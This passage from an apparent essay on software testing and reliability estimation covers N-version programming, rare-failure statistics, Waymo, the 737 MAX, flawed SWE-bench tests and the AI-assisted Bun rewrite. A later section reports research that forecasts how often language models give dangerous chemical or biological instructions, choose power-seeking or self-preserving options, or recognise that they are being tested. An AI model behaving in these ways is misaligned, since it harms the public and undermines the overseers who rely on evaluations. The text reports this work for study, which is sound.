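On these labels, checkers who read the code had the same weakness as the builders, while testers who ran the program largely avoided it. A checker has to apply the same rule that confused the engineer, but a tester can notice that the program handles a route wrongly. The testers also missed problems, but in other places.

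The sixteen faults are a small sample, and the people who looked for them were students. The psychologists chose which faults to insert, so the calculations give every fault equal weight. The data therefore show which faults each method tends to miss but not how often builders make each one, and we need both to estimate the covariance of d and m.

### Programs that go through the same tests

Tests can also make programs more alike. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, extended the earlier models to programs whose developers test and repair them. They assumed at first that testers recognise every failure and programmers repair every fault they find.

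Suppose that before testing, each of two programs has a 20% chance of failing on a certain input, and that half of all possible test suites would reveal the problem. If the testers choose a suite separately for each program, each has a 10% chance of still failing after testing, and the chance that both fail is 1%. If they use the same suite for both, there is a 50% chance that it misses the problem, in which case the chance that both fail is 0.2², or 4%. The overall chance that both fail is then 2%, twice as high as with separate suites, although each program still has a 10% chance of failing.

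For programs written by the same method, sharing a test suite always has this effect on average, unless every suite is equally effective. Sharing can still be the better choice when tests take a lot of work to write but little to run. Running every available test on every program then improves the programs so much that the loss of diversity matters less. Popov and Littlewood also compared a shared suite to a clarification of the specification that managers send to all the teams. The clarification removes a misunderstanding from all the programs if it is correct, but introduces the same mistake into each if it is wrong.

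The danger is greatest in *back-to-back testing*, which is differential testing of the programs against each other. In the worst case, where the programs always give the same wrong output when they both fail, this testing makes each program more reliable but not the pair. The testers repair only the failures that the other program would have exposed anyway.

### Programs written by language models

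Language models make it easy to produce many programs for the same task, so researchers have recently returned to these questions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems that write and run code. They gave the 1986 specification to 23 models, including several versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, and asked each for a program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed 200 random tests and were then tested on a million inputs.

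| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures of one program, per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures of three programs voting, per million inputs | about 40 | 131 |

Taking a majority vote among three programs cut failures by a factor of about three for the agents, against seventeen for the students. Voting helped the agents much less even though their programs look more diverse, having failed together nearly four times as often as independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students' programs. This must be because more of the agents' programs failed on the same input. On inputs that caused a joint failure, the agents' failing programs outvoted the correct answer in about three of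 every ten possible groups of three, compared with about three in a hundred for the students.

Results vary widely around the average. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three agent-written programs, 11,844 never failed on any of the million inputs. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that voting is useful in practice. But someone picking three programs in advance cannot know whether they have one of these groups without a reliable oracle and a very long test.

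Ron and colleagues found strong clusters of shared failures even across different programming languages and agents. They traced many of these failures to parts of the specification that are especially hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson, by contrast, reported that none of their students' shared faults came from an ambiguity. If Ron and colleagues are right, a tester who reads the same specification is likely to misread it in the same places. The models are also trained on overlapping data, which may give them the same misconceptions.

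*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures the overlap by comparing the benefit of voting among several programs with the benefit expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of three programs achieved 0.43 of the expected benefit, and groups of five achieved 0.44. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 0.3. Programs from the same model were also more alike than programs from different models.

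Both experiments compare programs with other programs, so they apply most directly to testing when developers use one model's program to check another's. The check will pass wherever both programs give the same wrong answer. A model that writes tests or reviews code might do better than this suggests, because looking for a fault is a different task from writing the program, just as the signalling testers caught faults that checkers missed. The model might also do worse if it starts from the same misreading of the specification. How often a model overlooks the faults that it or a similar model tends to make has to be measured separately, because it can't be worked out from the failure rates of programs.

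### Dependence too rare to see

All these experiments could detect shared failures because the programs failed often enough to count them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered what happens when failures are much rarer. Suppose three programs each fail about once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But suppose they fail together once in 100,000 hours because of a shared fault. The system would then fail more than 300 times as often as engineers who assumed independence would expect.

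A year-long test covers 8,760 hours and has about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The engineers would see each program fail about once, at different times, and could easily conclude that the programs have different faults. If the programs were ten times as reliable and failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test would probably show no joint failure either.

Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove that programs fail independently, if joint failures are frequent enough to appear, but can never confirm it for software as reliable as aircraft flight controls must be. In their example, a year without a joint failure is almost certain if the programs fail independently and 92% likely if they don't, so such a year is hardly evidence either way.

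## Can tests reach failures that are rare?

The shared fault in Butler and Finelli's example would probably escape a year of testing because it so seldom causes a failure. Faults in a single program escape for the same reason. If a fault makes a program fail on average once in T hours of use, and testers run the program for t hours under the same conditions, the chance that they miss the fault is

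m = e^(−t/T)

A thousand-hour test will almost certainly reveal a fault that causes a failure every 100 hours, but has a 99% chance of missing one that causes a failure every 100,000 hours. How often a fault causes a failure depends on how often the inputs that trigger it come up in real use, which may have little to do with how hard the code was to write. The midpoint line in Bloch's binary search takes a few seconds to type and fails only on lists of more than a billion items.

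### How much a clean run of tests can prove

Suppose a program fails on a random input with probability p. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, such a clean run would be very unlikely. To find the largest p that remains plausible, set the chance of a clean run to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

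p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n tests would all pass less than one time in 20. Statisticians therefore call 3/n a 95% upper bound, and *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6.

For example, the Therac-25 at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident there. With 500 clean treatments, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6%, so the hospital's record was compatible with a machine that gave an overdose to one patient in 170. To support a claim of one in a million, the hospital would have needed three million clean treatments. The required number is the same for a ten-line program as for a ten-million-line one, because the calculation uses only whether the program passed.

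The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the distributions of inputs in testing and in use must be identical, not merely similar. They give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. Operating records usually leave out maintenance, so they contain no failures of this kind. A new customer whose equipment occasionally sends that combination will see these failures, even though its inputs are otherwise the same.

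Testers must also notice every failure and know which conditions matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

### Ten billion hours

Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli thought such systems would usually cost too much to test more than ten copies, and with ten copies the average wait is about 114,000 years.

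Even these figures are optimistic, because a single failure is weak evidence of the true rate. By the rule of three, engineers would need 30 billion hours of testing without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is low enough. That would take about 340 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

### Repairing faults as they appear

In practice, engineers repair a program whenever a test reveals a fault, and the repairs usually make it more reliable. *Reliability growth models* extend this trend to predict how reliable the program will be after further repairs. Butler and Finelli asked whether these models would shorten the test enough, using data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected on six programs.

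One program, A1, failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. On average, each later repair divided the failure rate by about four. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement it may fail on only about 2.8 inputs in 10^15. If A1's trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to get there. The last bug would cause a failure about once in 10^14 inputs, or once in about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

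The estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, although the number of bugs to remove varied from 9 to 58. The last bug that must be removed causes failures only somewhat more often than the requirement allows, so finding it takes almost as long as showing that the requirement has been met. A program with few bugs is therefore not much easier to certify than one with many.

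IBM data show why progress slows down. In 1984, Ed Adams published estimates of how often individual faults in nine products caused failures, and Littlewood (2000) reproduces them in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. The figures below are for the first product. The last column follows from the other two, since each fault contributes to failures in proportion to how often it causes one.

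| Average operating time before the fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 1% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 2% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 10% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 13% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42% |

Fewer than 2% of the faults cause about two thirds of the failures, while the rarest 63% cause about 2%. Testers and early customers soon find the faults that cause frequent failures. After that, each fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. Littlewood describes a command and control system that averaged 289 seconds between failures after 22 times that long in testing, and 1,054 seconds after 70 times that long.

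This is good news for most customers. Adams concluded that, for faults that remain after long service, a typical user should generally install a fix only when the fault causes trouble, partly because a fix can introduce new faults. But a manufacturer with 10,000 machines in service could expect to see each 5,000-year fault about twice a year.

In all nine products, between 31% and 34% of faults belonged to the rarest class. If faults were harder to find in products that were harder to build, one might expect this share to vary more, though Adams's table includes no measure of how hard each product was to build.

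Littlewood also objected to growth models because the latest repair may have made the program worse, and there is no limit to how much worse. For safety-critical software, he recommended treating the program as new after each repair and counting only the failure-free running since then, so the rule of three applies again.

### Systems that can be tested fast enough

Test time depends on how often the system receives inputs in service and how quickly testers can run them. A system that receives one input a day gets so few in ten hours that each can have a much higher chance of failure, about 2.4 in a billion, and the system still meets the same requirement. If testing each input takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time is 1.3 years for this system and 16 days for one that receives an input a month, compared with 1.1 million years for one that receives ten inputs a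 second. They warned that slow systems usually need more computing for each input, and that testers also have to check whether each answer is right.

For small programs, it can be practical to run enough tests and check the results. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, ran 320 tests a second on one processor core for a control algorithm already in use, with an executable specification to check the answers. Claiming a failure rate of one in a million with 99% confidence takes 4.61 million tests without a failure, or about four hours at that speed. If a program took three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, a 32-core computer could try all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs within a day. Ashmore accepted that software that runs continuously would instead need 4.61 million hours of testing to claim a rate of one failure in a million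 hours.

A reactor's emergency shutdown system also suits this approach, because it rarely has to act. Engineers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England tested the software of its main protection system on the scale needed to show, with 99% confidence, that it would fail on at most one in 10,000 demands. Showing this takes about 46,000 demands without a failure.

### What other evidence can add

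In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit by a different route. They asked how much confidence an observer should have in a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and found that it has only an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. If the observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

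For a ten-hour flight with a one-in-a-billion risk of failure, t₀ must be about ten billion hours, the same as Butler and Finelli's figure.

An observer with good reasons to trust the system need not start from ignorance. Littlewood considers whether a careful development process, several versions of the program or a proof of correctness could supply those reasons. He argues that good practice is necessary, but that there are few records of how reliable software from a given process turns out to be, and that any single product may differ from the average. Engineers who rely on several versions would have to measure how often the versions fail together, and a proof may contain a mistake.

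When the authorities decided whether to license Sizewell B, tests had not yet covered a representative sample of demands. Experts therefore had to combine the test results with evidence about the development process and an automated analysis of the code, which could not handle some of the most complex parts. Their consensus was that this evidence supported a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands, but not the one in 10,000 originally required. A review of the rest of the plant's safety case found that one in 1,000 was enough.

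Sizewell B also had a much simpler, hard-wired backup. Littlewood suggested that engineers might estimate the chance that such a backup contains any fault at all, instead of how often it fails. If it has none, the two systems together cannot fail. If it has one, assume the worst, that it always fails when the main system does. Then, provided that the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup is perfect,

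P(both fail) = P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

If the main system fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. That is a hundred times lower than the failure rate that tests of the main system had to demonstrate. But the 1% is a judgement about a proof or a design, and no number of tests could confirm it directly. Littlewood noted that engineers' judgements about recent airliners had held up in service, while those about Ariane 5 had not.

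### Driverless cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND applied the rule of three to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

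Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven almost that far. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports the company's figures for 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around five American cities. According to these figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The differences are 841 and 55 crashes, which implies about 185 injury crashes compared with an expected 1,026, and about 3 serious ones compared with an expected 58. Three is a small number, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 3 and 58. If the true average for that distance were eight or more, three or fewer serious crashes would occur less than one time in 20.

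The same mileage shows much less about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three in 271 million miles, and Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles also applies only if there are no deaths. *Data*, a newspaper report on Waymo in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was killed by another vehicle. Counting this death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

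Using older data, independent researchers have confirmed some of Waymo's results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body for American car insurers, studied about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to the company's own figure. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

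The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo adjusts it for where its cars drive and adds an estimated 32% to police-recorded injury crashes, because people do not report every crash. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the benchmark leaves out motorways and does not match the time of day, and that it almost never snows where the cars operate. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) describes critics who think the comparison with an average human fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

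Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars are involved in far fewer injuries in the places where they have driven. It doesn't show how they would do in snow, and it is weaker evidence about the software now on the road. Under Littlewood's rule for safety-critical software, miles driven before the last software change would not count. The company drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. Even if it had not changed the software in those months and nobody had died, the upper bound on the death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate in 2013.

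### Estimating rare failures from few samples

The rule of three treats each test as a pass or a fail. Some newer methods get more information from each test, mostly for language models, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. A model may refuse a harmful request a thousand times and then comply.

One way to estimate how often a model fails in rare ways is *importance sampling*. Researchers make an altered version of the model that misbehaves much more often, and sample answers from that. They then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. For example, if half of the altered model's answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate of harmful answers is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimating probabilities of about this size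 from only 500 samples. With 500 ordinary samples, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. The estimate can be too low if the original model misbehaves in ways that the altered one rarely does.

Another approach is to break a rare event into a series of more common steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) discusses this approach for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. If one answer in a thousand reaches a warning level, and one in a thousand of those goes on to the harmful outcome, the overall probability is one in a million. Testers can measure each step separately with thousands of samples instead of millions.

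These methods estimate how often a model misbehaves on given inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked what the worst of a much larger set of inputs would do. For each test query, they measured the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They converted it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises, and kept the ten highest scores. The theory of extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ increases. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten points and extended it to the share that corresponds to the larger number of queries.

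Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the worst in a thousand has 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the trend follows a straight line, −ln p falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. Testers could make this forecast without seeing the model misbehave.

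Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

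They also forecast the probability that a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.05. They caution that these answers may not reflect what the model does with more open-ended prompts.

The simulated deployments in these experiments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas companies' models answer billions of queries. Small risks can also add up across many queries, even when no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of about 1.3 orders of magnitude.

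All these forecasts assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may change their queries in response to the model, and that people may use it in new settings. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. A model that recognises when it is being tested would also break the assumption.

Even a random sample can mislead if a rare kind of query behaves very differently from the rest. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) calls this the "hidden-mode regime". Suppose one query in 100,000 is of this kind. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none, while a million queries in real use will contain about ten. The forecaster then fits the forecast only to ordinary queries. If the rare kind is more dangerous, the forecast will be too low, and the test results won't reveal the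 mistake.

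## Is there an independent standard to test against?

The rule of three works only if testers recognise every failure, so they need a way, independent of the builder's belief, to know what the program should have done. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from possibly incorrect behaviour the *oracle problem*.

### What each kind of oracle can miss

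Suppose a routine calculates the sine of an angle. If it crashes, as Bloch's binary search did, anyone can see something is wrong. But a wrong number looks much like a right one, so the tester needs a standard to check the result against.

The tester might check a routine against a specification, such as "return the sine of the angle, correct to 15 digits", by comparing its results with a slower, more precise calculation. Like a machine-checked proof, this misses any mistake in the specification itself. If the specification calls for angles in radians but the customer's instruments supply degrees, the routine will pass every test and give the customer wrong answers.

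Testing a new routine against the one it replaces requires no written specification and covers details that nobody thought to write down. But the old routine's faults become part of the standard, so a new routine that copies a fault passes and one that corrects it fails. The comparison also can't test features the old routine lacked.

A second implementation written by someone else can also help test new features, but it may contain the same mistake, as the programs by Knight and Leveson's students often did.

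*Metamorphic testing*, which dates from 1998, checks a relation that should hold between several answers, so the tester does not need to know any single right answer. For example, adding another required word to a search should never produce more results. A program that computes sines should satisfy sin x = sin(π − x) and sin² x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1. A tester can check these relations on any angle without knowing its sine, but some faulty programs also satisfy both.

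| Fault in the routine | First relation | Second relation |
|---|---|---|
| Treats radians as degrees | Fails | Fails |
| Doubles every answer | Holds | Fails, because the sum is 4 |
| Gives every answer the wrong sign | Holds | Holds |

A tester could catch the wrong sign by also checking that small positive angles have positive sines, but would have to think of doing so.

According to Barr and colleagues' *A Survey on Test Oracles*, people have to judge the output when no other oracle is adequate. People judge much of what AI systems produce for this reason. They know unwritten expectations and norms. Someone looking at a graph of the routine's answers would notice at once if it was upside down, but not if the ninth digit of an answer was wrong. The survey describes human judges as slow, expensive and prone to error, and adds that many testers judge the results of their own tests.

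### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020). In both crashes, a sensor gave a false reading, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down.

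The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to raise the nose when the aircraft was flying at a high *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing's first design worked only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the acceleration were high, and could turn the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the acceleration condition. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. One false reading could now trigger MCAS, which could act again five seconds after the pilot corrected the stabiliser.

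Boeing accepted this partly because it assumed pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser as a familiar problem and respond within about four seconds, the figure in official guidance. Most airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed. MCAS turned the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds but the full 2.5 in ten. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), revealed that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

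The assumption also shaped the standard for judging the design. Because Boeing expected pilots to correct the problem quickly, it classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", well below "catastrophic". That classification allowed engineers to accept a function that depended on one sensor.

Boeing did test how pilots would react. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's September 2019 account, engineers moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would have moved it and watched how the pilots responded. They did not simulate a sensor failure. In the real accidents, the false sensor reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the instruments disagreed about speed and altitude, so the crews had to deal with more at once than the test pilots did.

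A tester checking MCAS against its requirements would have passed it, because it responded as they specified when the sensor reported a high angle of attack. The mistake was in the requirements and the assumptions behind them, and the simulator tests relied on the same assumptions. As with Ariane 5, one different test could have exposed the problem. Testers could have simulated a failed sensor with a crew who had never heard of MCAS, and the size of the program did not prevent them from doing so.

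The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have judged the 737 MAX independently. But Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports the committee's findings that Boeing employees carried out certification tasks for the FAA and that Boeing withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Earlier 737s also served as a standard. The FAA approved the first MAX by amending an existing certificate, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) describes the MAX as the 12th derivative of the 737. But the earlier 737s had no MCAS, so their safety record could not show whether MCAS was safe.

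### Requirements that turn out to be wrong

Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the software for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classified 87 of Voyager's errors and 122 of Galileo's as safety-related (Colyer, 2017, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*). These errors came most often from differences between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Coding mistakes inside a single module were rare by this stage, probably because earlier tests had caught them.

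Testers who checked each module against its written requirements would have missed most of these errors. Engineers found them by running the software with other parts of the spacecraft, whose behavior did not depend on the documents. Colyer points out that one can argue the development process worked, since it caught the errors before launch. The study counts only errors that testing found, so it cannot show how many similar ones testing missed.

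Some requirements cannot be written in advance because nobody knows them yet. Lutz and Mikulski's *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* found that engineers on complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements during and after deployment. Their earlier study of seven spacecraft, *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, looked at requirements that changed because something went wrong after launch. The original requirement was rarely incorrect. More often, engineers needed a new one to deal with a rare event or to make up for hardware that had failed or had unexpected limits.

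### Coding benchmarks with faulty tests

A standard can also be wrong in ways that make correct work fail. The benchmark SWE-bench tests whether AI models can fix real software problems. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects, where somebody reported a problem and a developer fixed it. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if the code it changes passes the developer's tests, which it has not seen.

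In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 of these tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on this set had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

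They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific details of the developer's solution. For example, one task asked for a tool to read the type information in Python code, and its tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. One task's tests covered three problems with a mathematical function, but the model had been told about only one. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

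The developers had written these tests to check their own solutions, so the tests depended on choices that had nothing to do with whether a solution worked. Three reviewers per task had not been enough to remove them. The 59.4% rate covers only tasks that a strong model often failed, so it probably does not apply to the whole set. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, about 16%, were flawed. It could not reveal much about tests so weak that wrong solutions pass, because a model would have appeared to solve those tasks.

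Models sometimes passed the flawed tests anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the parameter, so the model had probably seen the project's release notes in training. All the models OpenAI checked, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. A high score could therefore reflect memory of the answers as well as skill.

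OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automatic analysis.

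| Stage of the SWE-bench Pro audit | Tasks | Share of the 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 286 | 39.1% |
| Judged broken by agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Judged broken by the engineers | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimated from these results that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Besides overly strict tests and prompts that left out requirements, the reviewers found misleading prompts and tests that accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers chose acceptance of incomplete solutions as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any flaws in them.

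The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so at least ten percentage points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. The tests for those tasks may have been too weak, or the model may have guessed what the tests required or seen the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the research company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

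OpenAI has an interest in these results, since unfair tests lower its own models' scores. But an independent critic audited all of SWE-bench Pro and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable (*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*). That figure leaves out tests that are too lenient, so it is compatible with OpenAI's estimate.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. He hoped Rust would prevent many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun, because Rust's compiler rejects code that makes them. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, and Sumner estimated that translating it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes doing the translation in 11 days, with up to 64 copies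 of Anthropic's Claude working at once. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's product.

The main standard was Bun's existing test suite. Its developers had written it in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so it could test either version without changes. On Linux it had 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms and he had made sure that the tests were really running. Other copies of Claude also reviewed each change, starting from the assumption that it was wrong. They caught mistakes that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

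Critics complained that the developers had changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Jarred Sumner answered on Hacker News that they had changed 28 test files, mostly to add new tests, and had not deleted any files or removed checks from existing tests. In some cases they changed the input. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error because the program would run out of space. The Rust version needed less space per level and read the file successfully, so the developers raised the nesting to 200,000 levels. Like the strict tests in SWE-bench, this one depended on an accidental detail of an earlier solution.

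After the merge, users and developers found 19 faults that the translation had introduced. In one, the Zig code performed a necessary step inside a check that always ran. Rust removes the equivalent check from the version that users receive, so that version skipped the step, while the version that developers use for debugging still worked.

Another fault involved a table of file names. The Rust code had a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit, and the program then went one place past the end of a list because of a second mistake, which the AI had copied from the Zig version. The Zig version could not have served as a standard for finding this second mistake, because it contained the same one.

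The test suite mostly checked Bun's output, which some memory errors do not change. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) summarises a user's report, made shortly after the merge, that the new code allowed such errors in parts that Rust treats as safe. Miri is a tool that looks for these errors while a program runs. If it finds one, the code is definitely unsound, but Rust's documentation warns that if it finds none, the tester may simply need to try more inputs. The developers also began generating random inputs for the parts of Bun that read files. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 corrections.

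People outside the team also tested the new version. The database company Prisma ran the same script on both versions to investigate a memory leak. The Zig version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version's peaked at about 118 megabytes in 4,096 rounds. By July the Rust version was running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where Willison (2026) found the names of 563 of its source files. Sumner reported that hardly anyone had noticed the change.

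The first stable Rust release, Bun 1.4.0, followed on 20 August. The notes for Bun 1.4.1 list at least 14 faults that were new in 1.4.0, including network requests that timed out too early and a function that failed to delete folders. The notes don't separate faults caused by the translation from faults caused by other changes in 1.4.0, which included many new features and two rewritten networking modules, so it is impossible to calculate from them how many of the translation's faults the tests missed. The test suite seems to have caught the great majority, because failures in 972 files had to be fixed before the merge and only 19 faults were known about two months later. But neither count includes faults that nobody has noticed yet.

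### When a hard build is easy to test

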